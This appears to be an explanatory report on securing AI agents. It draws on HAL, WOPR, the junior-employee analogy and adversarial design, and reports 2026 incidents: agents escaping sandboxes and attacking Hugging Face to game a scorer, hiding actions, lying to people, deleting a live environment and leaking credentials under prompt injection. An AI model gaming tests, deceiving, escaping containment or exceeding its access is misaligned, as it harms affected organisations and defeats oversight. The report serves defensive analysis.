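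The number of agents is one of the clearest differences. HAL is the only computer in control of the ship, so Bowman can end the danger by disabling it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents managed to communicate. When a large share of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, the rest went on copying data. Shutting down a group like this requires stopping every agent and revoking any stolen keys they have left for others to use.

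HAL knows the hibernating astronauts will die without life support. Many of the Hugging Face agents knew they were breaking a limit, but their reasoning was mostly about the test. Knowing that an action is forbidden is different from knowing that it will hurt someone. At least one agent recognised that it could delete running servers and chose not to.

HAL also deceives the crew. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that some agents tried to hide what they were doing, although most of the deceit the outside investigators found was aimed at the scorer. Mythos 5 acted more like HAL in the AI Security Institute's test, when it lied to real people about its malicious code, though it may not have known they were real.

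None of the agents in the reported cases controlled anything that kept people alive. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, noted that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. HAL is therefore more useful here as a warning about future uses than as a description of what happened. An agent that would break into a server to improve a test score might do serious harm if that server ran medical equipment, even if its goal had nothing to do with the patients.

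The endings also differ. The astronauts in the film suspect HAL early but can do little about it, and Bowman knows which machine he has to stop but has difficulty reaching it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if the right people had understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems on 13 July, but Redwood Research points out that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after that date.

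### *WarGames* as a closer match

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives a computer called WOPR control of its nuclear missiles after many officers in a drill refuse to turn their launch keys. A teenager connects to WOPR by accident, thinking it belongs to a games company, and asks to play Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR starts a simulation that convinces the military that Soviet missiles are on their way. WOPR keeps playing after the teenager disconnects and eventually tries to obtain the codes to launch real missiles, because it is trying to win and does not distinguish the game from reality.

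This is close to what happened when Anthropic tested its models in Irregular's environments. The prompt described a simulation, but the internet connection was real. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for part of the exercise, and OpenAI's model apparently made the same kind of mistake in a similar test. Anthropic's internal research model concluded for a time that it was inside a copy of the whole internet. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) emphasizes the role of the people who built such environments.

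Mythos 5 is less like WOPR. Telling WOPR that the missiles were real might have solved the problem, but Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers gave it strong evidence that it was on the real internet. By contrast, Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised that a company was real.

*WarGames* is a poor match for the Hugging Face attack, even though that attack also began in a test. Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face's systems were outside their task, so they were not confusing a game with reality. The film also doesn't fit OpenAI's search agent, which got around a working network block in September while looking for information. Too little is public about Meta's model to say which film it resembles.

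The two films also suggest different precautions. WOPR's operators needed to physically disconnect its exercises from real weapons and keep officers in place who could refuse to fire. Those precautions are more relevant to a developer running hacking tests. HAL's operators needed to divide its powers and resolve the conflict in its orders, which is more relevant to a company giving an agent control of its email, payments and backups.

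### Does the comparison make people imagine a will?

Critics of film comparisons worry that readers will ask what software wants, as audiences do with film characters. News reports already encourage this. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) summed up the Hugging Face story with the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Scientific American cautioned that the word "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice. At the Black Hat security conference, a speaker named McDaniel complained that "we are anthropomorphizing these bits of math", according to SC Media. He thought people should treat agents like cloud servers, which engineers replace without giving them names.

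People who work with agents find it hard to avoid describing them as wanting things. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test at Armadin, a security startup, in which an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. "It's going to want to win at all costs," said Evan Peña, one of the company's founders. His remedies, which included clearer rules of engagement, more context and added guardrails, were ordinary and don't depend on the agent wanting anything.

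The same reply applies to HAL. The astronauts would also have died if a software fault had turned off their hibernation pods, and a rule requiring a person's approval for the shutdown could have saved them in either case. Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* argues that a real agent trained to maximise a score can treat logs and restrictions as obstacles without any malice.

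It is unclear who first used HAL to argue that engineers should treat agents as hostile. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which predates the 2026 incidents, makes a milder argument. It opens with HAL and proposes that organisations manage AI systems as potential insiders, meaning trusted people or systems that may misuse their access. Martin and Mercer had already extended the term to AI in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. They list intention and access as separate characteristics of an insider, so an organisation can limit what a system can reach before settling whether it has intentions. They also defend some anthropomorphism as a source of ideas to test, but warn that what looks like calculated deceit may have a simpler explanation.

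An agent's aims matter to security design because they affect which parts of a system it is likely to attack. A machine that fears being turned off has a reason to attack the off switch, as HAL does. The agents at OpenAI had more reason to attack records that might reveal how the scorer worked. An engineer who expected another HAL might protect the off switch well and leave those records exposed.

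## Why do people compare an agent to a junior employee, and where does that fail?

Comparing an agent to a junior employee gives managers a sensible way to assign and check its work. The comparison is less useful for security because it leads companies to give an agent more access as trust grows, and a good record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness in an agent than in a person.

### The case for the comparison

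Companies already know how to supervise a newly hired graduate. A manager sets a small task, reads the result closely, explains the mistakes and sets a larger task next time. The graduate starts with access to a few systems and gains more over the following months. The manager is responsible for the work throughout.

Joseph Fuller of Harvard argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026) that companies miss out on AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. He recommends treating agents "less like new technology and more like employees", with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* adds that each agent needs a human owner and should begin with limited access.

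Programmers make a similar comparison between AI coding tools and junior developers. *Why Senior Java Developers Are Using AI Coding Tools Wrong* (Eisele, 2026) recounts a talk by Aleksander Stensby, who pointed out that nobody fires a junior developer for submitting messy code. Colleagues review it and explain what good code looks like, and Stensby thinks people give up on AI tools without making that effort.

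People can compare an agent to a junior employee without believing it is a person. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, say the same agent may work as an expert when analysing a large dataset and as an intern in an unfamiliar situation. They cite the bank BNY, which onboards and monitors its "digital employees" but keeps people accountable for the results. Treating an agent like a junior employee also means starting with limited trust, which is clearly better than giving it access to someone's whole inbox immediately.

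### Fear of dismissal

The prospect of being fired and prosecuted deters most junior employees from breaking into another company's servers, even when no supervisor is watching. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and its nearest equivalent to a threat of punishment is a low score in training. OpenAI's search agent escaped in September even though its training run penalised escapes.

The people around an agent do face consequences, so the junior-staff model requires a human owner. Calling the agent an employee may weaken that safeguard. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues asked managers in human resources and finance to check documents containing errors. They told some managers that the documents were written by an AI tool, others by a human colleague called Alex, and the rest by an AI team member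 called Alex-3.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the study presented the AI as an employee. Krass is more cautious, reporting that most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but that managers whose companies already had AI "employees" checked the work 16% less intensively when it came from Alex-3 than from the unnamed tool. One manager told the researchers that when their agent Kevin gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The evidence is mixed, but a company can avoid the risk by keeping the same management routine without giving the agent a name.

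### Learning on the job

Managers supervise junior staff less closely as the staff improve. tianpan.co's *Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error* (2026) argues that an agent, unlike a junior engineer, will never learn the company's systems, however often it works on them. An article on ryanmccue-ca.pages.dev similarly compares the agent to a contractor with amnesia, who needs a complete brief every time.

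The objection goes too far, because teams can write their corrections into files that the agent reads at the start of each job, which is how Stensby proposes to teach it. Anthropic says that a growing share of the material its agents work from carries over between sessions. But an outsider who gets a hidden instruction into one of these memory files can influence every later session.

The developer can also replace the model, and a company that switches to the new version has, in effect, a new employee with the old one's access. Mythos 5.2 reached outside a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. That change was an improvement, but it means months of experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

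### Asking when unsure

A sensible junior employee who gets stuck asks for help, but according to tianpan.co (2026), an agent is more likely to guess confidently. In one case from March 2026, an AI-written program for cleaning up Slack repeatedly exceeded the messaging service's request limit because the limit wasn't visible to the AI when it wrote the code.

Agents do sometimes ask for clarification. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its models, which found that Claude Code paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. On complex tasks, it paused more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki.

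But asking what an ambiguous request means is different from asking for permission. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no doubt about the limit, so an instruction to ask when in doubt would not have stopped them. Almost none of the agents considered alerting a person.

### Working at human speed

A manager can keep up with a junior employee because both work at about the same pace. The software company Docker used the Hugging Face attack to show what happens when they don't. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) assumes that a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each action the agents took:

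17,600 × 30 seconds = 528,000 seconds, or about 147 hours.

Hugging Face had sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Reviewing one cluster at a time would still take a long time:

6,280 × 30 seconds = 188,400 seconds, or about 52 hours.

At eight hours a day, that is more than 18 working days of review for the single actions and six and a half for the clusters, while the whole campaign lasted four and a half days. The 7,677 actions on 11 July would have kept eight reviewers busy for a full working day without a break.

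Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in concluding that human approval cannot be the main control. The 30-second figure is only an assumption. The actions came from hundreds of agents, and a single coding agent fixing a bug takes far fewer.

A manager reads a junior employee's finished draft rather than watching them type it. Reviewing finished work suits agents too, as long as any harm is visible in the result and someone can still undo it. Such a review would have come too late to stop the OpenAI model that published internal research on a public page.

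### Approval fatigue

The alternative is to approve each action before it happens, but people who have to approve many actions stop reading them carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The fall in attention is more worrying than the approval rate, which does not prove carelessness because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's later sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

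People also approve actions they shouldn't even before they have had much time to get tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants whose approval was needed for every action let through 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or about 40%.

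Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, so Docker's 30 seconds looks generous. But the simulation had no real consequences, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

Another group in Yan's study set general rules in advance and so received fewer requests, about 11 on average. Being interrupted less did not make them more careful, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that still came to them.

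Part of the problem is that the approval request may not contain what a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information may lie outside the action itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

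More checking can make a system less safe because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has already approved hundreds of routine ones. The second reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action, even though their system nominally has more oversight. An attacker could also cause this fatigue deliberately, a possibility that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes to work by Google DeepMind.

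Approval fatigue particularly undermines the junior-employee model, which relies on a growing record of good conduct. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Two hundred approvals in a row may therefore not show that an agent has earned trust, because the person may have been clicking "approve" out of habit.

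Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. A good manager supervises a capable employee in much the same way. Anthropic cautions that this approach works only if the user notices when the agent goes off track, which gets harder as the agent's work becomes more complex or several agents run at once.

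### Ordinary skills

Many office controls work because most employees could not get past them. Few junior employees could find an unknown flaw in the company's software, as OpenAI's agents did, and fewer would spend days looking for one to finish a routine task.

The same agent may still do a beginner's work. A CodeRabbit study of 470 proposed code changes, cited in an article on ryanmccue-ca.pages.dev, found 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-generated changes as in those written by people. The study dates from 2025, and models have improved since. But an agent can improve at breaking into systems without improving as much at writing reliable code, so a manager who judges it by its clumsy code could badly underestimate what it can do to a network.

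### One employee or hundreds

A junior employee is one person with one account, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents. Most of them ran on the same model, so a weakness in one was likely to be present in the others, and removing one agent would have changed very little.

A company would not normally give a new graduate a senior engineer's login, but a coding agent can end up with one by default. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) explains that a coding agent typically runs with the identity of the person who started it and inherits everything that person can reach. The company then has no separate account on which to set tighter limits for the agent.

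### Do companies trust junior staff?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that treating an agent like a junior employee never meant trusting it fully. Companies already restrict what new employees can access, require two people for sensitive changes and watch for insider threats. On this view, an agent with too much access is a sign of bad management, and companies should apply their rules for staff properly.

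An outage at Amazon supports the comparison. In December 2025, according to Docker's account of Financial Times reporting, an engineer asked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a small bug and gave it the engineer's own level of access. Kiro deleted the whole live environment to rebuild it, and a service that shows customers their spending went down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a control many companies already use for people.

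Docker replies that a person with the same access would probably have asked a colleague before deleting everything. If so, the formal rules were always too loose, and the caution of ordinary employees made up for it. Using an agent instead removes that protection, so a company that gives an agent the same permissions as a junior employee may be taking a larger risk than it realises.

The comparison may hold better when an attacker uses deception. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that told it to send credentials outside the company. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, although it reports no test of contractors. For both agents and contractors, the reliable protection is to keep the credentials out of reach.

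### What a good record can justify

Most of the comparison holds as a guide to supervising work. Small first tasks, complete instructions, close review and a named human owner all help with agents, and a team can measure whether the results are improving. The main difference is that the team should review work more strictly again when the model or type of task changes.

Limiting a new agent as one would a new employee is useful for security, but the comparison is misleading about when to lift those limits. Six months of good replies to customers may justify letting an agent send routine replies without review, because the record covers that task. That record is poor evidence of what the agent would do if it had the password to the customer database and its task turned out to be impossible.

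## What is the case for designing as if the agent were an adversary?

A company can't know in advance how an agent will behave when its task turns out to be impossible, or when a web page it reads contains a hidden instruction. Under the adversarial assumption, engineers don't try to predict this. They ask what the agent could do with its access, and set limits there. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

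1. An agent may do harm by mistake, because an outsider has taken it over, or because it is pursuing something its owner would not want.
2. From outside, these can look the same.
3. The agent may be skilled enough to find weaknesses that the system's designers missed.
4. The design should therefore limit the damage whatever the cause.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that engineers can build limits that work whatever the cause. At least some limits do, such as keeping passwords outside the sandbox.

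### Do agents go wrong often enough to matter?

AI developers themselves accept that agents can go wrong in several ways. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists outside attacks on agents, accidental harm from misaligned actions, and agents that become insider threats. The published cases include no agent that set out to hurt people, but mistakes, takeovers by attackers and forbidden shortcuts are enough to justify designing as if the agent were an adversary.

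Planning for failure makes sense even when a model rarely goes wrong, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1% of single attacks, but attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded about 5–6% of the time. Engineers would consider a website's login broken for the same reason if it accepted a wrong password once in every thousand tries.

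AI safety and computer security tend to judge safeguards by different standards. AI developers judge training and classifiers by how much they lower the rate of bad behaviour, while a security engineer who fixes a known flaw expects the fix to work every time. A single control can meet that standard, though no whole system does. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, misses about 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

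Low rates are a better argument when nobody is attacking and the usual protections are on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry for security staff, similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack showed an upper limit rather than normal behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran its coding product's automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

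A company whose agent can do little damage may reasonably decide that such protections are enough. But if an agent has access to a production database, one dangerous action that the reviewer misses may be enough to cause serious damage.

### Can anyone tell the causes apart?

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton (2026), writes that an agent that drifts from its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". Hugging Face's experience supports this. Its staff could see that an AI agent was attacking them, but at first they could not tell whose it was or that it was trying to pass a test.

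The claim is too strong once investigators have the agent's records. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and work out much of what the agents were trying to do. Even then, identifying the right cause can take time. In July, Anthropic explained its own incidents as mistakes about what was real, but it withdrew that explanation in September.

A control that blocks or allows an action has to work much faster than organisations typically contain insider incidents. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that containment took 67 days on average. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running their first command to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

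Sometimes an attack gives model-level defences nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's checked for actions that departed from the user's wishes, but when a researcher at the company tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, Claude's actions matched the user's instruction. Blocking the outgoing data would have worked without anyone having to judge whether the request was genuine.

The premise supports limits that apply before anyone knows why an agent misbehaved. The cause still matters after an incident because it determines the fix, such as a new password for a stolen account or retraining for a model that learned from a bad reward.

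### How skilled does the agent have to be?

The two escapes at OpenAI show that agents can find gaps their designers missed. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) notes that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it also left an operating-system flaw unpatched that had been public for weeks. Defenders therefore have to worry about known flaws as well as new ones.

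In the "Lessons for Security" section of its technical report, OpenAI tells designers to assume that models may find and exploit new flaws, gain higher privileges and attack the controls themselves. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions that look harmless when engineers assess them one at a time.

The SANS diary is more sceptical: it calls the techniques mundane and says that the strongest models solve only about 10–20% of tasks in hacking tests such as ExploitGym. It advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborates it. Hugging Face's logs and the outside investigation have since corroborated it.

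The 10–20% figure is not very reassuring either. OpenAI found that across many attempts, its models produced at least one correct answer for 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. An agent trying to escape a sandbox may also get many attempts, and it needs only one to work.

The diary's practical advice nevertheless agrees with OpenAI's. It tells defenders to assume that agents will "find and pull any thread you leave loose", and to isolate them in sealed environments like those analysts use to run malware.

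This premise is the least certain of the three for an ordinary office agent. But a weaker version is often enough, because in the tests that people had mistakenly left online, Claude needed only basic techniques to enter real systems.

### The comparison with untrusted code

Engineers already design systems as if ordinary software might be hostile. A web browser runs programs written by strangers every time someone opens a page. Most are harmless, but the browser can't identify the ones that aren't, so it confines them all.

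*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, applies the same rule to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and aims to block forbidden actions "regardless of their cause", without assuming or ruling out that the model is misaligned. An operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program, and the paper argues that the software around an agent should meet the same standard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a scam, and argues that protections must still work after the model has been compromised.

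The argument therefore doesn't depend on the agent being malicious. Forrester, a research firm, warned after the Hugging Face attack that security designs based on an assumption of benign intent will miss this kind of failure, because agents can pursue an authorised goal by unauthorised means. That warning is sound, but Forrester also wants companies to secure intent itself, and it promotes its own framework for doing so. Monitoring an agent's apparent aims may give useful early warning, but a limit that relies on judging those aims correctly will fail when the judgement is wrong.

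Security rules are harder to write for an agent than for ordinary code. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives new tasks in everyday language, and a task may change while the agent is working on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into exact, enforceable rules as an open research problem.

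The conclusion is weaker because a boundary can stop an action, whatever its cause, only if someone has forbidden it. If an agent is allowed to email customers, the boundary will let through damaging emails as well as useful ones.

### Likelihood and damage

A simple formula shows how the two ways of designing differ:

risk = likelihood of failure × damage if it fails

The junior-staff model mostly makes a failure less likely, through clear instructions, review and experience. Assuming the agent is an adversary mostly helps limit the damage, because designers have to consider what would happen if the failure occurred anyway.

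Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds from an account holding $1 million, and once in 10,000 jobs the agent pays out as much as it can. The average loss is $100 per job. If better instructions make the failure ten times rarer, the average loss falls to $10. If the shop instead caps each job's refunds at $500, it falls to five cents.

The cap also protects the shop if its estimate of one in 10,000 is badly wrong. This is the cap's main advantage, since a new model or a broken tool can change the likelihood without warning. But the shop also needs a cap on the total, because an agent that failed on 2,000 jobs in a row could still empty the account.

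Averages also don't show how unevenly the losses are spread across jobs. Without a cap, the shop loses nothing on most jobs and $1 million on one, which might bankrupt it.

Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. Risk can therefore rise even as behaviour improves. If risk is the likelihood of failure multiplied by the possible damage, an agent that fails half as often but can do ten times as much damage is five times as risky.

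The damage can be hard to calculate, because a list of permissions can leave out indirect routes, such as the one through OpenAI's package service. The SANS diary gives another example. Check Point, a security company, found that the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code blocked ordinary web traffic but left another channel open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

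Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do, but it can also make a violation more likely, because a blocked agent may look for a forbidden way to do its task. A company that removes access an agent needs should therefore give it a way to report the problem and stop.

A company that distrusts an agent and sets tight limits on it when designing the system may not need to watch it so closely afterwards. Anthropic, for example, offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without asking a person to approve each action.

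### Three layers and one shared weakness

Because any single limit may fail, designers usually add more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of protection without saying what each one is worth. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances. Three layers that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together with this probability:

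0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million.

Now suppose that the layers also share a weakness that disables all three once in 1,000 times:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001, or about once in 1,000.

The system is now about a thousand times more likely to fail completely than the first calculation suggested. Making each layer ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the shared weakness would still disable all of them one time in 1,000. Adding a fourth layer that also fails one time in 100, but doesn't share the weakness, would cut the chance of complete failure to about one in 100,000.

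OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind. Every sandbox could reach it, so it undermined both the network block and the separation between agents. More sandboxes of the same design would have given more agents access to it.

It is hard to make layers fail independently, even when different people build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared programs written separately by different programmers for the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

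The failures of AI models are correlated too. The same paper describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore not multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent.

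*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) discusses an earlier test of seven protections against attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the two protections tended to fail on the same attacks. Most of this pattern disappeared when they compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the protections may fail together because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. That explanation is little help to a defender, because a capable attacker will look for those attacks.

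That is also why the arithmetic can underestimate the risk from agents, since it assumes that failures are accidents that happen at a fixed rate. An agent that searches for a weakness, or shares one with hundreds of other agents, can turn a rare failure into a repeatable one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough, which is a good reason to use several. But the number of layers matters less than whether one discovery can defeat them all.

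### Where worst-case design should stop

If worst-case design aims to remove every risk, it has no natural stopping point. Engineers who assume that an agent may defeat any control can always imagine another failure, such as a flaw in the sandbox or in the program that checks the sandbox.

Designing as if the agent were an adversary still requires trusting some components. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on certain parts working correctly, including the operating system, the isolation software, the written policy and the mechanism that enforces it. The paper recommends keeping these parts small so that engineers can check them thoroughly. The adversarial assumption moves trust from the model to components that are easier to inspect but can also fail.

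The formula suggests that a designer can stop once the owner could accept the worst outcome that remains. Clinton applied this test to an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. The agent could read system logs, write Slack messages and draft documents, but not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome Clinton's team could construct was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in an already restricted channel, and they accepted that risk.

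Clinton also warns that refusing every request will lead employees to connect agents to company systems without telling anyone. A strict design may therefore leave the company less safe than a looser one if employees work around it.

Another objection is that the same reasoning could justify distrusting harmless tools. A spelling checker can make mistakes, and an attacker could tamper with it. But it can't look for ways around restrictions, and it needs access only to the text it is checking. The likely damage is a misspelled word, so a company would gain almost nothing by giving it a security review designed for agents. If the same checker ran inside an agent that could read every file and send email, the review would be worthwhile.

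Sometimes the simplest option is not to use an agent. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand ask organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, such as dropping a low-value process altogether.

### Distrust in proportion to access and ability

A middle position between trusting every agent and treating every agent like malware is to distrust an agent more as its access and abilities grow. An agent that summarises public reports and can't send anything needs few precautions. One that reads strangers' emails and can make payments needs strict limits, even if it has never made a mistake. A highly skilled agent in a hacking test needs a strong sandbox even if it has no access to anything valuable, because it may find a way out that the sandbox's designers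 didn't know about.

Official advice is close to this position. The Australian guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. OpenAI advises companies to limit an agent's authority to the task at hand and to treat the material it works from as untrusted.

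Gradual expansion resembles the junior-staff model, in which supervision loosens as skill grows. Under the middle position, however, a more skilled agent needs stronger limits because it can do more with the same access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the possible damage too great. It expected to release models of similar ability once defenders had strengthened important systems.

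Nobody can measure an agent's ability once and rely on the result. AISI says it accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access during tests and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. After its agents targeted real people, it concluded that containment should not depend "on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Clinton's incident agent also behaved unexpectedly after Anthropic replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent worked out the cause before any person had arrived, then asked another agent, which could write code, for a repair. A person reviewed the change before it reached the live system, so the existing limits still worked.

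This incident also shows a weakness in one of Clinton's rules. He says that if an agent reads nothing an attacker could have written, the risk specific to agents is "near zero". That is reasonable for prompt injection, but the agent in this incident read only internal material and still did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face without an outsider directing them. So an agent needs limits on what it can change even if it reads only trusted material.

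Clinton draws a better rule from the upgrade, which is to base limits on the agent's access and actions rather than on what today's model seems able to do. A company that follows this rule doesn't have to predict each new skill, but it has to review the limits whenever it connects the agent to a new system or to another agent with its own powers.

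## What does such a design look like in practice, and what does it cost?

The published designs rely mostly on ordinary security measures. Developers close the network, keep credentials away from agents, separate the agents from one another, monitor them and test whether the restrictions hold. These measures have required AI companies to pause training for weeks and use a lot of extra computing power. An ordinary company can probably use much less time and computing power if it gives its agent a narrow job, although comparable figures are hard to find.

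### What each control is for

Blocking outbound connections by default limits data loss and harm to outsiders. The agent can contact only approved addresses, even if a hidden instruction or a bad shortcut leads it to try others. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as mandatory for coding agents. It recommends a short list of approved addresses, a company-wide blocklist that users can't override, and human approval for any other address. These limits don't protect the computer the agent is working on, so NVIDIA also wants companies to stop the agent from changing its own settings or anything outside the project folder.

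An agent that needs to use a credential often doesn't need to see it. A separate service can hold the password and add it to approved requests, so the agent has no password to copy or pass on. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a leak. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and supplying only what the task requires. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, says that the damage at Hugging Face was worse because of a permanent database password and a reusable key to the company's private network.

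Giving each agent its own environment, identity and permissions keeps one agent's failure from spreading. If an agent hands part of its job to another, CoSAI says it should pass on no more authority than it has. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a credential they all shared. Material left in a sandbox can also carry a problem from one job to the next, so NVIDIA advises destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it regularly, such as weekly.

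Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts if someone can stop the run and knows when to do it. In June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue. CoSAI wants alerts for blocked attempts too, because otherwise the agent's owners may never learn that it was testing its limits. The guidance led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that agents should not be able to write to the logs, and that a person should review any request to delete logs.

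Regular testing catches mistakes in the other controls. Anthropic believed its test environments at Irregular were offline, and a check before each run could have shown that they weren't. CoSAI recommends such a check before any agent starts work.

### Different boundaries for different products

Anthropic uses a different design for each of its three main agent products, depending largely on where the agent works and how well its user can supervise it.

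In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer. Claude can do very little damage there, but it also can't work directly in the user's folders or keep a workspace for the next session.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer because it needs the files and tools there. Most of its users can read a command and judge whether it is safe, so Anthropic relies partly on their approval for actions outside the sandbox.

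Anthropic does not expect the office workers who use Cowork to judge technical commands, so it wanted a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's expertise. Users can make a shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Cowork's virtual machine also gets its own limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's credentials.

The same model may therefore need a stricter boundary when working for an accountant than for a programmer. Anthropic advises companies to use mature isolation software where they can, because the parts Anthropic built itself were the weakest.

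### What was in place before July 2026

Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive in early April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared internal services. Its own models were already looking for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

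The drive missed hacking tests, especially those run in other companies' environments. For these, Anthropic relied largely on one protection, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The network rule on Anthropic's own clusters had no effect in other companies' environments.

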